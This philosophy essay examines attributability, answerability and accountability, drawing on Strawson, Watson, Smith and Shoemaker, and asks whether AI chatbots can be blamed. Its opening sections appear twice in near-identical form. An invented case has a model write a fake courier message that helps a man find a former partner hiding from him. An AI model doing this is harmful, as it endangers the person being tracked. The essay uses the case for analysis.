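# Attributability, answerability and accountability: three tests for blaming AI systems

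## What does it mean to be responsible in one sense but not in another?

Moral responsibility is the relation between an agent and their conduct that makes it appropriate to praise or blame them for it. In ordinary speech, the word can also refer to a duty, as in "rich countries have a responsibility to help poor ones", or to a cause, as in "the frost was responsible for the burst pipe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates the difference between causing something and being to blame for it with someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but whether anyone should blame her is a further question.

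Blame takes more than one form. Suppose a salesman talks an elderly widow into replacing a working boiler. Her neighbour may think him callous. Her daughter may ring him up and ask how he justifies it. The widow may resent him and want her money back. All three treat the salesman as responsible, and in most cases they will all be right or all be wrong, so we usually need only one word. But their responses rest on different conditions, which philosophers call attributability (for the neighbour's judgment), answerability (for the daughter's question) and accountability (for the widow's resentment).

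Most writing on responsibility concerns human beings, and its hard cases are children, people with severe mental illness and people damaged by a brutal upbringing. AI systems are now another. Chatbots draft letters and answer questions for almost anyone, including people who want help wronging somebody. Whether the system itself can be blamed for that help depends on what each kind of responsibility requires. The usual accounts of those requirements come from a debate that began several decades before chatbots.

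### Resentment and the quality of will

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) set out to reconcile two camps in the debate over determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human choices. The optimists, as he called them, thought that blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they are effective ways of regulating behaviour. The pessimists replied that effectiveness is the wrong sort of basis, because a person has to deserve punishment, and nobody can deserve it without a freedom that determinism rules out.

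Strawson thought it better to begin with people who are involved with each other, and with their gratitude, resentment, forgiveness, love and hurt feelings, because punishing and condemning allow a certain detachment from the person on the receiving end. He called these responses reactive attitudes. We treat each other as responsible through them, and he asked what they are responses to.

In Strawson's example, a man treads on your hand. If he does it by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt or malice, but you will not resent him in the same way. The difference is in the quality of his will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference toward others that his act shows. Indifference matters as much as malice here, and a man who treads on your hand because your existence does not count for him may have no wish to hurt you. Gratitude follows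 the same pattern, since a benefit that reaches you as a side effect of somebody's other plans may be welcome without calling for thanks. Sometimes, as with a deliberate insult, the attitude is nearly the whole injury.

Strawson thought that resentment, indignation and guilt all rest on a demand that people show one another some degree of regard. We feel resentment when others fail to show it to us, indignation when they fail to show it to someone else, and guilt when we fail to show it ourselves. He doubted that anyone could have one of these feelings with no capacity for the others. Someone who readily resented slights to himself but never felt indignant on another person's behalf would be a kind of "moral solipsist".

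There are two ways to talk someone out of resentment. One is to offer an excuse, such as that the offender didn't know, didn't mean to, or was pushed. An excuse shows that this act carried no ill will, but the offender remains a fully responsible agent, and you may still resent him for something else. The other is to offer an exemption, such as that he is only a child or is in the grip of a delusion. An exemption shows that he is not a proper target of reactive attitudes such as resentment at all. Strawson described both groups of pleas without using these labels, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, come from a later essay by Gary Watson (1987).

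An exemption changes how we relate to someone. In ordinary dealings we take what Strawson called the participant attitude, in which we argue, take offence and make up. Toward an exempt agent we tend to take the objective attitude, seeing them as someone to treat, manage or train. Strawson wrote that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". He thought the objective attitude could include fear, repulsion, pity and some kinds of love, and *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a later book on his lecture, adds frustration, relief and disappointment. The attitude excludes resentment, gratitude and forgiveness.

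Taking the objective attitude toward someone does not mean that they are exempt. Strawson pointed out that we can view normal adults this way for a while, as a refuge from the strain of dealing with them, as an aid to policy, or out of curiosity. He also admitted that he was working with "crude dichotomies", and that the objective and participant attitudes, though opposed, can be present in the same situation.

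Strawson argued that determinism gives no one an excuse or an exemption. It does not imply that everyone who causes an injury does so in ignorance, which would be "the reign of universal goodwill", and abnormality cannot be everybody's condition. He also thought that no theory could make people give up the participant attitude. This part of the lecture has drawn much criticism, because if resenting people is simply part of human life, it seems that nobody could criticise a community for resenting the wrong people. R. Jay Wallace has replied that facts about responsibility do depend on our practices, but that those practices involve a commitment to fairness, which gives us a standard for criticising them.

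Many of Strawson's successors put the point in terms of fittingness. An emotion is fitting when it is a correct response to what its object is like, as fear is to danger. Fear of a tiger is fitting even when it does you no good, and resentment may be fitting even when expressing it would be unkind or useless. Whom resentment fits depends on what exactly it represents about a person, and the more it represents, the fewer agents it fits. Philosophers disagree about what it represents. For Peter Graham, it represents the person as having violated a requirement of respect. Gideon Rosen adds the thought that the person deserves to suffer for it, and Jada Strabbing adds the thought that the person could have acted with a better will.

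### Watson's two faces of responsibility

Strawson's lecture explains what it is to resent someone and when we stop, but it does not distinguish resentment from thinking badly of a person because of what he did. Watson drew that distinction in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), which answers Susan Wolf's criticism of the "real self" theory. On that theory, people are responsible for whatever comes from their own values. Wolf's best-known counterexample is JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to be like his father, imprisons and tortures his subjects, and is happy to be the man he is. His cruelty comes from his own values, but his upbringing left him unable to see what is wrong with them. Wolf thought it might therefore be unfair to hold him responsible, and a theory that merely traced his acts to his real self seemed superficial to her.

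Watson answered that the theory correctly describes one face of responsibility and that Wolf was looking at the other. The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a graduate student's detailed notes on the essay, describes his use of Peter van Inwagen's anecdote about a colleague who professed not to believe in moral responsibility but still called somebody's conduct shoddy. Van Inwagen found this inconsistent. Watson thought the colleague could mean what he said without being committed to any adverse treatment of the offender. Calling conduct shoddy attributes it to a fault in the agent, which is already one way of blaming him. On this face of responsibility, "judging blameworthy is virtually blaming", so the colleague could not consistently go on denying responsibility altogether.

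Blaming someone in the sense of holding him to a demand involves more than judging him blameworthy, so it is possible to make the judgment without blaming him. Watson argued that holding people accountable means making demands on them, and that being entitled to make a demand means being entitled to attach some liability to ignoring it, whether a penalty or only the indignation of others. He held that it is unfair to expose people to sanctions they had no reasonable opportunity to avoid, so accountability requires control. Judging a person by a deed does not raise this question of fairness. Lack of control matters to that judgment only where, as with hypnosis, it suggests that the conduct was not really the agent's own.

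That explains the mixed feelings many people have about someone like JoJo. Watson considered an offender whose "squalid circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult" to develop any respect for the standards he broke. The cruelty is his, and we still judge him by it. On Watson's account, our pity leads us to withhold the demand that he meet those standards, and the hostility that goes with it. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) draws the same distinction between being responsible, which concerns the agent's connection with the action, and holding responsible, which concerns the interaction between the agent and the moral community.

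The Fourth Heaven raises several objections to Watson's account, including one good one. If holding people accountable is unfair only when it makes them suffer something they could not avoid, it is hard to see what could be unfair about blaming the dead, or even what blaming them could involve, since they cannot suffer from it. The same goes for a living person who is indifferent to everyone's opinion, and we readily blame such people. This seems to me to count against the role Watson gave to sanctions, and much less against his distinction between attributability and accountability.

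## What does it mean to be responsible in one sense but not in another?

Moral responsibility is the relation between an agent and their conduct that makes praise or blame for that conduct appropriate. The word "responsibility" can also refer to a duty, as when people say that rich countries have a responsibility to help poor ones, and "responsible" can refer to a cause, as when they say that the frost was responsible for the burst pipe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates the difference between causing something and being to blame for it with someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but whether anyone should blame her for it is a further question.

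Blame comes in more than one form. Suppose a salesman talks an elderly widow into replacing a boiler that works well. Her neighbour may think him callous, her daughter may ask him to justify what he did, and the widow may resent him and want her money back. All three treat the salesman as responsible, and usually they are all right or all wrong, so ordinary language uses the single word "responsible". But their responses depend on different conditions, which philosophers have named separately. The neighbour's judgment concerns attributability, the daughter's question answerability, and the widow's resentment accountability.

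Most writing on responsibility concerns human beings, and its hard cases are children, people with severe mental illness and people damaged by a brutal upbringing. AI systems are now another hard case. Chatbots draft letters and answer questions for almost anyone who asks, and some people ask for help in wronging somebody. Whether the system itself can be blamed for such help depends on what each kind of responsibility requires. The usual accounts of those requirements come from a debate several decades older than these chatbots.

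### Resentment and the quality of will

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) tried to reconcile two camps in the debate over determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human choices. The optimists, as he called them, thought blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they regulate behaviour effectively. The pessimists replied that effectiveness is the wrong sort of basis, because a person has to deserve punishment and nobody can deserve it without a freedom that determinism rules out.

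Strawson began with the gratitude, resentment, forgiveness, love and hurt feelings of people who deal directly with each other, rather than with punishment and condemnation, which allow a certain detachment from their target. He called these responses reactive attitudes. We treat each other as responsible through these attitudes, and he asked what we are responding to when we have them.

In his example, a man treads on your hand. It may hurt just as much if he does it by accident while trying to help you as if he does it out of contempt or malice, but you will resent the contemptuous man in a way that you will not resent the clumsy one. The difference is in the quality of will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference toward others that an act shows. Indifference matters as well as malice, since a man who treads on your hand because your existence does not count for him may not wish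 to hurt you. Gratitude follows the same pattern, since a benefit that reaches you as a side effect of somebody's other plans may be welcome without calling for thanks. Sometimes, as with a deliberate insult, the attitude is nearly the whole of the injury.

Strawson thought these feelings rest on a demand that the people we deal with show some degree of regard. We feel resentment when they fail to show it to us, indignation when they fail to show it to someone else, and guilt when we fail to show it to others. He doubted that these reactions could be completely separated. Someone who readily resented slights to himself but never felt indignation on another person's behalf would be a kind of "moral solipsist", and Strawson was not sure that such a person was even possible.

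People talk each other out of resentment in two ways. One is to offer an excuse, such as that the offender didn't know, didn't mean to, or that somebody pushed him. An excuse shows that this act carried no ill will, but the offender remains a fully responsible agent, and you may resent him tomorrow for something else. The other is to claim an exemption, such as that he is only a child or lives in a world of delusion. An exemption shows that he is not a proper target of reactive attitudes at all. Strawson described both groups of pleas without these labels, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, come from a later essay by Gary Watson (1987).

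An exemption changes the stance we take toward someone. In ordinary dealings we take what Strawson called the participant attitude: we argue, take offence and make up. Toward an exempt agent we tend to take the objective attitude, seeing them as a candidate for treatment, management or training. Strawson wrote that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". The objective attitude can still include fear, repulsion, pity and some kinds of love, according to Strawson, and *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a later book on his lecture, adds frustration, relief and disappointment. The objective attitude excludes resentment, gratitude and forgiveness.

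But taking the objective attitude toward someone does not show that he is exempt. Strawson pointed out that we can look at normal adults this way for a while, as a refuge from the strain of dealing with them, as an aid to policy, or out of curiosity. He also admitted that he was working with "crude dichotomies", and that the objective and participant attitudes, although opposed, can be present in the same situation.

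Strawson argued that determinism gives no one an excuse or an exemption. It does not imply that everybody who causes an injury does so in ignorance or for an acceptable reason (that would be "the reign of universal goodwill"), and abnormality cannot be everybody's condition. He also did not think that human beings could give up the participant attitude because of a theory. This part of the lecture has drawn a good deal of criticism. If resenting people is simply part of human life, it seems that nobody could criticise a community for resenting the wrong people. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace has argued that facts about responsibility do depend on our practices, but that a commitment to fairness is part of those practices, which gives us at least some basis for criticising them.

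Many of Strawson's successors discuss responsibility in terms of whether emotions such as resentment are fitting. An emotion is fitting when it is a correct response to what its object is like, as fear is to danger. Fear of a tiger is fitting even when it does you no good, and resentment may be fitting even when expressing it would be unkind or useless. Whether resentment fits someone depends largely on what thoughts it contains, and philosophers disagree about what these are. For Peter Graham, the thought is that the person violated a requirement of respect. Gideon Rosen includes the thought that the person deserves to suffer for what he did, and Jada Strabbing the thought that he could have acted with a better will. Resentment fits fewer agents as more such thoughts are included in it.

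### Watson's two faces

Strawson's lecture explains what it is to resent someone and when we stop, but it is less helpful on what it is to think badly of a person because of what he did. Watson separated the two in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), which answers a criticism by Susan Wolf. Wolf was criticizing the "real self" theory, on which people are responsible for whatever they do out of their own values. Her best-known counterexample is JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be like his father, imprisons and tortures his subjects, and is happy to be the man he is. JoJo's cruelty comes from his own values, but his upbringing left him unable to see what is wrong with them, so Wolf thought it might be unfair to hold him responsible. A theory that only traces his acts to his real self seemed superficial to her.

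Watson's answer was that the theory correctly describes one face of responsibility, while Wolf was concerned with the other. The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a graduate student's detailed notes on the essay, recounts how he used Peter van Inwagen's anecdote about a colleague who professed not to believe in moral responsibility but still called somebody's conduct shoddy. Van Inwagen found this inconsistent. Watson thought the colleague could sincerely call the conduct shoddy without committing himself to any adverse treatment of the offender, but could not consistently deny responsibility altogether. Calling conduct shoddy attributes it to a fault in the agent, which is already one way of blaming him. On this face of responsibility, "judging blameworthy is virtually blaming".

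In the accountability sense, blaming a person is more than judging him blameworthy, so it is possible to make the judgment without blaming him. Watson argued that to hold people accountable is to make demands on them, and that being entitled to make a demand means being entitled to attach some liability to ignoring it, whether a penalty or only the indignation of others. Imposing a liability raises a question of fairness, and Watson held that it is unfair to expose people to sanctions they had no reasonable opportunity to avoid. Accountability therefore requires control. Judging a person by a deed does not raise this question of fairness, and a lack of control matters to that judgment only where, as with hypnosis, it suggests that the conduct was not really the agent's own.

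This explains the mixed feelings many people have about someone like JoJo. Watson considered an offender whose "squalid circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult" to develop any respect for the standards he broke. The cruelty is his, and we still judge him by it. On Watson's account, our pity makes us hold back the demand and the hostility that goes with it. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) draws the same distinction between being responsible, which concerns the agent's connection with the action, and holding responsible, which concerns the agent's dealings with a moral community.

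One of the objections to Watson in The Fourth Heaven is a good one. If accountability needs control because it is unfair to make people suffer what they could not avoid, it is hard to see how the explanation applies when we blame the dead, who do not suffer from it, or a living person who cares nothing for anyone's disapproval. But this objection weakens Watson's view of sanctions much more than his distinction between the two faces of responsibility. One could keep the distinction and look for some other account of what a demand involves.

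### Three senses of the word

An agent is responsible in the attributability sense when an act expresses something about the agent, such as its character or concerns, so that others can judge the agent by it. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, describes this as whether an action shows who someone is and where she stands on questions of value. An agent is responsible in the accountability sense when resentment, indignation, demands or sanctions toward it are fitting. Accountability involves other people in a way that attributability does not. *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's remark that responsibility has three terms, since one is responsible to somebody for something, and the "to somebody" matters most when there is a demand to meet.

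An agent is responsible in the sense of answerability when others can intelligibly ask it to justify what it did with its own reasons. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, notes that nobody has to answer for some things, such as her height or her heartbeat. "Why are you so short?" can be a request for an explanation, such as genes or childhood diet, but not for a justification, because the person is not short for any reason of her own. The condition is fairly easy to meet. Smith does not require that the agent thought the matter over beforehand, can remember her reasons, or can be asked for them by anyone in a position to do so. The agent only needs to have had reasons that one could reasonably expect her to defend.

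The salesman's conduct can be attributable to him, and he can be answerable for it, even when it is doubtful that he is accountable. Suppose he despises people who don't check what they are buying. His sale to the widow expresses that contempt, so the neighbour is right to call him callous. He is also answerable, because he has reasons: she could afford it, and someone else would have sold her a boiler if he hadn't. They are bad reasons, but they are his, and the daughter can argue with them. Normally he would be accountable too. Now suppose he grew up among swindlers who beat him whenever he let a customer off, and he never had much chance to learn that a trusting old woman has any claim on him. He still has the contempt and the reasons, but if Watson is right about fairness, it is doubtful that the widow's resentment is fair.

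A different change puts answerability in doubt. Suppose the salesman has no such views and sells nobody anything they don't need, but has always been short with old people. He is ashamed of it and can't think of any justification. The neighbour may still count this against him, but the daughter's request for a justification seems misplaced, because his manner doesn't appear to rest on a judgment he could defend. Smith would suspect that it rests on a judgment he doesn't acknowledge. David Shoemaker holds that the three senses are separate kinds of responsibility, while Smith holds that they are fundamentally one kind. A salesman who sincerely believed that the old boiler was dangerous, on the other hand, has an excuse. He showed no contempt, so there is little to hold against him except perhaps carelessness.

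### A language model and a false courier

A language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts, first so that the program predicts the next word well across an enormous body of writing, and then so that it replies as a particular character, usually a courteous assistant with a name. That character is the model's persona. A conversation is one run of the program on the text that the user and the model have produced so far. The same weights serve many conversations at once and ordinarily don't change with use, and nothing passes from one conversation to the next unless the developer has added some form of memory. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with stalking or fraud. This training makes a refusal likely when a conversation resembles the cases it covered, but it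 sometimes fails. Someone who blames "the AI" may therefore mean the weights, the persona, or a single conversation.

In an invented case, a man's former partner has moved house and blocked him. He does not know her new address, but her sister does. He asks a chatbot to write a text message to the sister that looks as if it comes from a courier firm with a parcel to deliver, so that she will reply with the address.

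In version A, he tells the model in the same conversation that the woman has moved and blocked him, that she does not want him to know where she lives, and that he means to find her anyway. The model writes the message. In version B, he hides this and claims to work for a small courier firm that has a parcel for a customer whose address is out of date, with the sister as the only contact on file. The model writes much the same message. In version C, he makes the request exactly as in version A, but the model refuses. Harmful compliance occurs when an AI system carries out a request that serves a wrong against someone, as the model does in versions A and B.

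Some days after the events in Version A, someone asks the model why it wrote the message. It may be the man, who returns to the old conversation, which still contains his request and the message. Or it may be the woman, whose sister has shown her the message. She pastes it into a new conversation and describes what happened. Either way, the model gives its reasons. It says it treated the request as ordinary drafting and gave too little weight to the woman's wish not to be found, and then it apologises.

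## Are there three kinds of responsibility or only one?

The woman in the courier case might think the model callous, demand that it justify the message, or resent the model. Could one of these responses be appropriate when another is not? David Shoemaker thinks this is true of our responses to some human beings. Angela Smith disagrees, because she thinks the same condition must hold for any of the three to make sense.

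### The view that Shoemaker attacked

Smith built her view on things people do without choosing to. *Flavors of Responsibility* (Meyer, 2016) retells an example in which Smith forgets a close friend's birthday and is horrified when she remembers a few days later. She didn't decide to forget, and she didn't foresee that her friend would be hurt. Most of us would still think she had something to answer for. Smith argues that what we forget depends partly on what we think matters, and that we can ask a person to defend her view of what matters.

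She generalised this into what she calls the rational relations view, on which people are responsible for something if and only if it is rationally connected to their evaluative judgments. These judgments are their views, often spontaneous and unspoken, about what counts as a reason for what. On this view, people are responsible for most of their beliefs, desires and emotions, for what they notice, and for much of what they neglect to do. Blaming them for any of these always means demanding, at least implicitly, that they justify it.

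Smith took much of this from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and critics treated the two as allies. Levy read both as holding that attributability is all there is to responsibility. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, thought they had instead given an account of answerability and mistaken it for the whole subject, so that they ran attributability together with it and neglected accountability. Smith reused the article's main title for her reply. She welcomed the label "answerability", since earlier critics had taken her to be explaining only how we judge people's virtues and vices. By then, Scanlon had published a 2008 book in which he no longer tied moral criticism to even an implicit demand for justification, so the position these critics attack is now more Smith's than his.

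### Caring about a serial killer

Shoemaker looked for things that reflect on a person even though it would be senseless to ask her to justify them. His most persuasive case is the mother of a serial killer, who sincerely judges her son to be worthless as a human being but can't stop caring about him. He also describes a woman who still cares about her ex-husband although she knows that he treated her horribly. He thinks attachments like these can rest on nothing more than the fact that the person is hers, and that they "float free" of anything the women would accept as a justification. A demand for justification is an attempt to communicate, so it has a point only if the other person has some way to respond, and the mother has none.

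But unlike her height, her love explains much of what she does and shows what sort of person she is, and others may decide how to deal with her based on it. Shoemaker concluded that her love is attributable to her, and that she is responsible for it in that sense, although she isn't answerable for it.

He made a similar point about irrationality. A man who is afraid of spiders but sincerely believes that they are harmless is irrational. We can ask him to defend the fear or the belief, but it makes no sense to ask what he sees in being irrational, since nobody holds two conflicting attitudes for a reason. Yet we do criticise people for irrationality.

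Smith has a good reply to the spider case. Once we have established that an employer is responsible for despising black applicants and for turning them away, nobody would go on to ask whether he is also responsible for his racism, as if it were a separate attitude. In the same way, the man is responsible for his irrationality because he is responsible for the fear and for the belief. Smith admits that the parallel is imperfect, since contempt is objectionable by itself, while the fear and the belief may each be unobjectionable alone. She suggests that one of the two must be mistaken. That seems enough, because when we call the man irrational we are telling him to reconsider one or the other, and he can do that.

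Smith has more trouble with the case of the mother. A woman who gave up her son at birth and never heard of him again would presumably not feel this way about him, so Smith infers that the mother's love responds to a shared history, which gives her reasons for it even if other reasons outweigh them. Shoemaker answers that the history may explain the love without justifying it in the mother's eyes. Smith rightly admits that she sees no way to settle this with examples. People who have once been ill after eating oysters often can't face them again, and their disgust depends on that history without resting on any judgment about oysters.

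Smith then grants that the mother's love may involve no judgment, but asks why we should call her responsible for it. Shoemaker's test for attributability was roughly that a feature lies at the heart of what moves the agent and helps to explain her attitudes and conduct in moral matters. Smith points out that obsessive-compulsive disorder, Tourette syndrome and severe depression often meet this test too, and we don't hold people responsible for those. She imagines someone calling Joe a coward, or a disloyal friend, because he hasn't visited Bill in hospital. The speaker takes it back on hearing that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Smith thinks this is because words such as "cowardly" presuppose that the person is answerable.

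That example doesn't decide the matter, because Shoemaker can also explain the retraction. If a compulsion kept Joe at home, his absence doesn't express what he cares about, and so it was never attributable to him. But someone who called the mother devoted would hardly take it back on learning that she could offer no justification for her devotion. To treat the two cases alike, Smith has to insist that the mother does have reasons, and Smith has conceded that she can't show this.

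### Answerable without an answer

In *Answerability without Answers*, Hubbs (2013) offers Smith's side a better reply to the case of the mother. He grants that she has no justification to give but denies that this stops her from being answerable.

He borrows from Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* examines the question "Why?" that we ask people about what they are doing. Someone who takes your umbrella thinking it is her own will reject the question "Why did you steal that?", because she didn't know that she was stealing. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it" accepts that the question applies to him but has no reason to give.

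Hubbs concludes that an answerability demand can have two purposes. One is to learn the person's reasons, and for that purpose it would indeed be pointless to ask the thief or the mother. The other is to call on the person to defend what she did or disavow it. A person can disavow an intention by giving it up, or an action in progress by stopping. The thief can't undo his theft, but he can give up any claim that it was legitimate. The mother can't stop loving her son, but she can say that he doesn't deserve her love, and in saying so she treats it, unlike a sneeze, as an attitude that reasons bear on.

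A defender of Shoemaker might object that the thief could have acted differently if he had thought about it, while no amount of thinking will change the mother's feelings. Hubbs replies that this makes control the test of responsibility, when the view he defends was meant to explain responsibility for attitudes we don't control.

This reply works for the mother, but it makes people answerable for more than Smith wants. Hubbs says that phobias can also be open to the demand for disavowal, whereas Smith holds that people aren't responsible for genuine phobias. Consider a woman with a compulsion to wash who says that her hands are clean and that she has no good reason to wash them again. She has disavowed her behaviour just as the mother disavowed her love. If that makes the mother answerable, it seems to make the washer answerable too, but Smith's argument against Shoemaker depended on her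 not being answerable. Anyone who wants to use both replies needs to explain why the washer's disavowal doesn't make her answerable.

### Carnations and a golf club

The other half of Shoemaker's 2011 argument separates answerability from accountability. Every year George gives his wife Martha carnations for their anniversary. They are her least favourite flowers, and he misses every hint until she gives up hinting. In a second story, Martha finds proof that George is having several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. On Shoemaker's account, the George of the first story has disappointed Martha's hopes for the marriage, so he is answerable: she can assess his reasons and expect less of him. In the second story he has flouted a demand that defines the marriage, so he is accountable, and Martha may sanction him, if only by expressing her resentment. (Shoemaker doesn't claim that the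 golf club is a proportionate sanction.)

Smith changes the first story so that one year Martha snaps and resentfully asks George why he bothers. George is the same man and has done the same thing in the same way, so it would be odd if his kind of responsibility changed because his wife lost her temper. Smith thinks the two stories differ only in how serious the failing is. Disappointment, resentment and open reproach lie on a single continuum, and all of them presuppose that the person is answerable. Which response we ought to have depends on how bad the failing was, our relationship with the person, and perhaps whether we are in a position to complain.

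She seems right about George. But George has all the usual capacities of an adult, so no story about him could show that the capacities for answerability and for accountability are different. We would need someone who is open to one kind of response but never to another, whatever he does. Shoemaker's next book is about such people.

### Three qualities of will

Shoemaker writes in *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (2018) that his 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, grew out of the ambivalence many of us feel toward people with psychopathy, autism, dementia, mild intellectual disabilities or terrible upbringings. We tend to respond to them as responsible in some ways but not others, while earlier theories mostly put them wholly inside or outside the community of responsible agents. Shoemaker traced the difficulty to Strawson's phrase "quality of will", which interpreters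 have understood as quality of character, of judgment, or of regard for others. He kept all three and matched each with its own family of emotions.

| | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of the agent | character | judgment about the worth of reasons | regard for others |
| Typical responses | admiration; disdain, contempt | pride, approval; regret, disapproval, disappointment | gratitude; anger, including resentment and indignation |
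| What the response moves us to do | emulate the person we admire | change how we decide, when we regret | confront the offender and demand acknowledgement |
| Capacity the agent needs | a "deep self" of cares and commitments | access to reasons against what it did | empathy |

A person's deep self consists of what she cares about emotionally and the values she is committed to. Animals and very young children may not have one. Having one doesn't require any understanding of morality, so someone who can't see what is wrong with cruelty can still be cruel in the full sense, and contempt can be a fitting response to them.

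Answerability requires more. Shoemaker thinks that when we demand an answer from someone, we are asking why he did something *instead of* not doing it. The widow's daughter wants to know why the salesman sold her mother a new boiler instead of leaving the old one alone. He can see that there was a reason to leave it, since it worked, but he judged that his commission mattered more. Someone who could see no reason to do otherwise didn't judge one option better than the other, and it would make no sense for him to regret his choice.

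According to Shoemaker, the aim of anger is to get the offender to take up the victim's point of view and acknowledge what he has done to her. So anger fits only an agent with some capacity for empathy, meaning the ability to feel what others feel, or at least to see what matters to them as a possible reason for doing something. This kind of regard for others is closer to perception than to judgment. As Talbert (2016) explains in a review of Shoemaker's book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, someone can therefore be accountable for a cruel whim that reveals nothing about her character.

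Shoemaker claims that none of the three kinds of responsibility requires either of the others. He argues that many adults with mild intellectual disabilities have poor moral judgment but good empathy. It may be unfair to criticise their reasoning, but they can feel what they have done to someone, and it may be fitting to demand that they do. They are accountable without being answerable, which one might not expect if accountability were simply the most demanding of the three.

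### The psychopath

The psychopath is Shoemaker's main example of a person who passes one test and fails another. Clinicians measure psychopathy by degrees, with a checklist of traits that includes superficial charm, habitual lying and a lack of empathy or remorse. Philosophers usually discuss an idealised psychopath, who reasons well, makes plans and succeeds in life, but cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it.

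A psychopath's cruelty is his own, since it comes from what he cares about, and Shoemaker thinks disdain for it is fitting but anger is not. You can tell a psychopath that you are angry with him, but the point of anger is to get him to appreciate what he has put you through, and he can't.

It is less clear whether the psychopath is answerable. In the précis, Shoemaker lists psychopaths as attributable and answerable but not accountable. Talbert reports a more qualified verdict from the book, where the psychopath can feel regret only in an attenuated sense and isn't a fitting target of disapproval when he judges that other people's interests give him no reasons. The two verdicts may be compatible. A psychopath who has robbed a shop can say why he did it instead of staying at home, because he can see that he might have been caught. But he can't say in the same way why he hit the shopkeeper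 instead of sparing her, because he saw no reason to spare her that he could have weighed. So he could be answerable for his carelessness but not for his cruelty, in which case we should assess answerability separately for each sort of reason.

Some evidence suggests that real psychopaths resemble the ideal one in this respect. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong describes experiments in which he and his collaborators gave prisoners a priming task, which tests whether a word such as "murder" triggers a negative response in under a second, too fast for deliberate control. Prisoners who scored low on psychopathy had this response, but it was much weaker or absent in those who scored high, although they responded normally to unpleasant things with no moral content. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can recite moral rules without appreciating them, and he follows Shoemaker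 in holding that their acts are attributable to them but that they are not accountable. The experiment shows that psychopaths lack something, but it may not be an appreciation of wrongness, since a judge who has tried two hundred murders might have lost the same reflex and still know very well why murder is wrong.

Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, raises a related objection to an argument of Shoemaker's about criminal law. Shoemaker infers from psychopaths' emotional deficit that they are insensitive to moral reasons, and from this that they are not criminally responsible. Finlay finds the key terms ambiguous and argues that once they are made precise, the argument either equivocates or conflicts with the empirical evidence. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, defends a conclusion similar to Shoemaker's in a way that avoids this problem. Levy argues that even if psychopaths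 grasp moral requirements, their actions lack the sort of content that full blame calls for.

### Is attributability enough for resentment?

Matthew Talbert, who sides with Smith and Scanlon, agrees with Shoemaker that psychopaths' cruelty is attributable to them, but holds that this is enough to make resentment appropriate. In *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (2021), Talbert compares two people who knowingly injure you to get what they want, without considering whether it is justified. One is capable of moral understanding but doesn't use that ability, while the other is a psychopath who never had it. They know the same facts, act on the same considerations, and treat your welfare as no reason to hold back. Talbert doesn't see why an unused ability should make only the first a fitting target of resentment.

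Dana Nelkin, his opponent in that article, thinks the psychopath isn't even cruel. She distinguishes failing to respect someone from disrespecting them, and uses an imaginary creature of Watson's called Psychlops, whose only thoughts about reasons concern what is tasty and how to get it. When Psychlops eats you, it is ferocious, but it is too simple to be malicious. Nelkin doubts that a psychopath, who can't see anyone's interests as reasons, shows any more ill will than Psychlops does. She also imagines a psychopath who happens to enjoy other people's happiness and tries to produce it. We wouldn't call him kind, she says, because he does nothing for anyone else's sake, and by the same standard the ordinary psychopath isn't cruel.

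Talbert answers that psychopaths, unlike Psychlops, weigh many sorts of reasons, live among us as colleagues and relatives, and can oppose your interests precisely because they are yours. He also thinks something like gratitude toward the cheerful psychopath wouldn't be inappropriate, even if "kind" isn't quite the right word for him.

Talbert's comparison of the two wrongdoers is a serious problem for Shoemaker, but it doesn't settle what kind of anger is at issue. In the 2016 review, Talbert allows that Shoemaker may be right about anger that seeks acknowledgement. He argues that there is also anger that simply responds to unjustifiable cruelty, whether or not anyone could get through to the person responsible. We are angry at the committed Mafioso without expecting him to see our point. Shoemaker could reply that the Mafioso's empathy is only dormant. But if there are two sorts of anger,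 both philosophers may be right, and part of their disagreement is over which sort to call resentment.

### What this means for a model that writes the message

In version A of the courier case, the man tells the model that he is looking for a woman who is hiding from him, and the model writes the message. Many people would naturally say that the model was callous but that it would be silly to resent it. Whether they can consistently say both depends on whether human beings have three kinds of responsibility or only one.

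If Smith is right, calling the model callous is like calling Joe a coward. It presupposes that the conduct reflects the model's own assessment of reasons, which we could intelligibly ask it to defend. Anyone who thinks the model makes no such assessments has to withdraw the word, though they may still call the model dangerous or badly made. If the model is answerable, we can't rule out resentment by saying that a model is the wrong kind of thing to resent. We can only argue about how serious the failing was and who is entitled to complain. On this view, a model passes all three tests or none. On Talbert's version, too, an AI system to which we could truly attribute cruelty would be open to resentment, even if it had no moral understanding.

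If Shoemaker is right, a model could be responsible in one sense but not in another. It might have something like lasting cares, so that its conduct shows what it is like, and still lack the empathy that anger appeals to. It would then be in the same position as his psychopath. But this comparison assumes that the model has a deep self, which is disputed. Nobody doubts that a psychopath wants things and that other people's interests get in his way, while a sceptic about AI may think that a model has no more of a deep self than Psychlops has, or much less.

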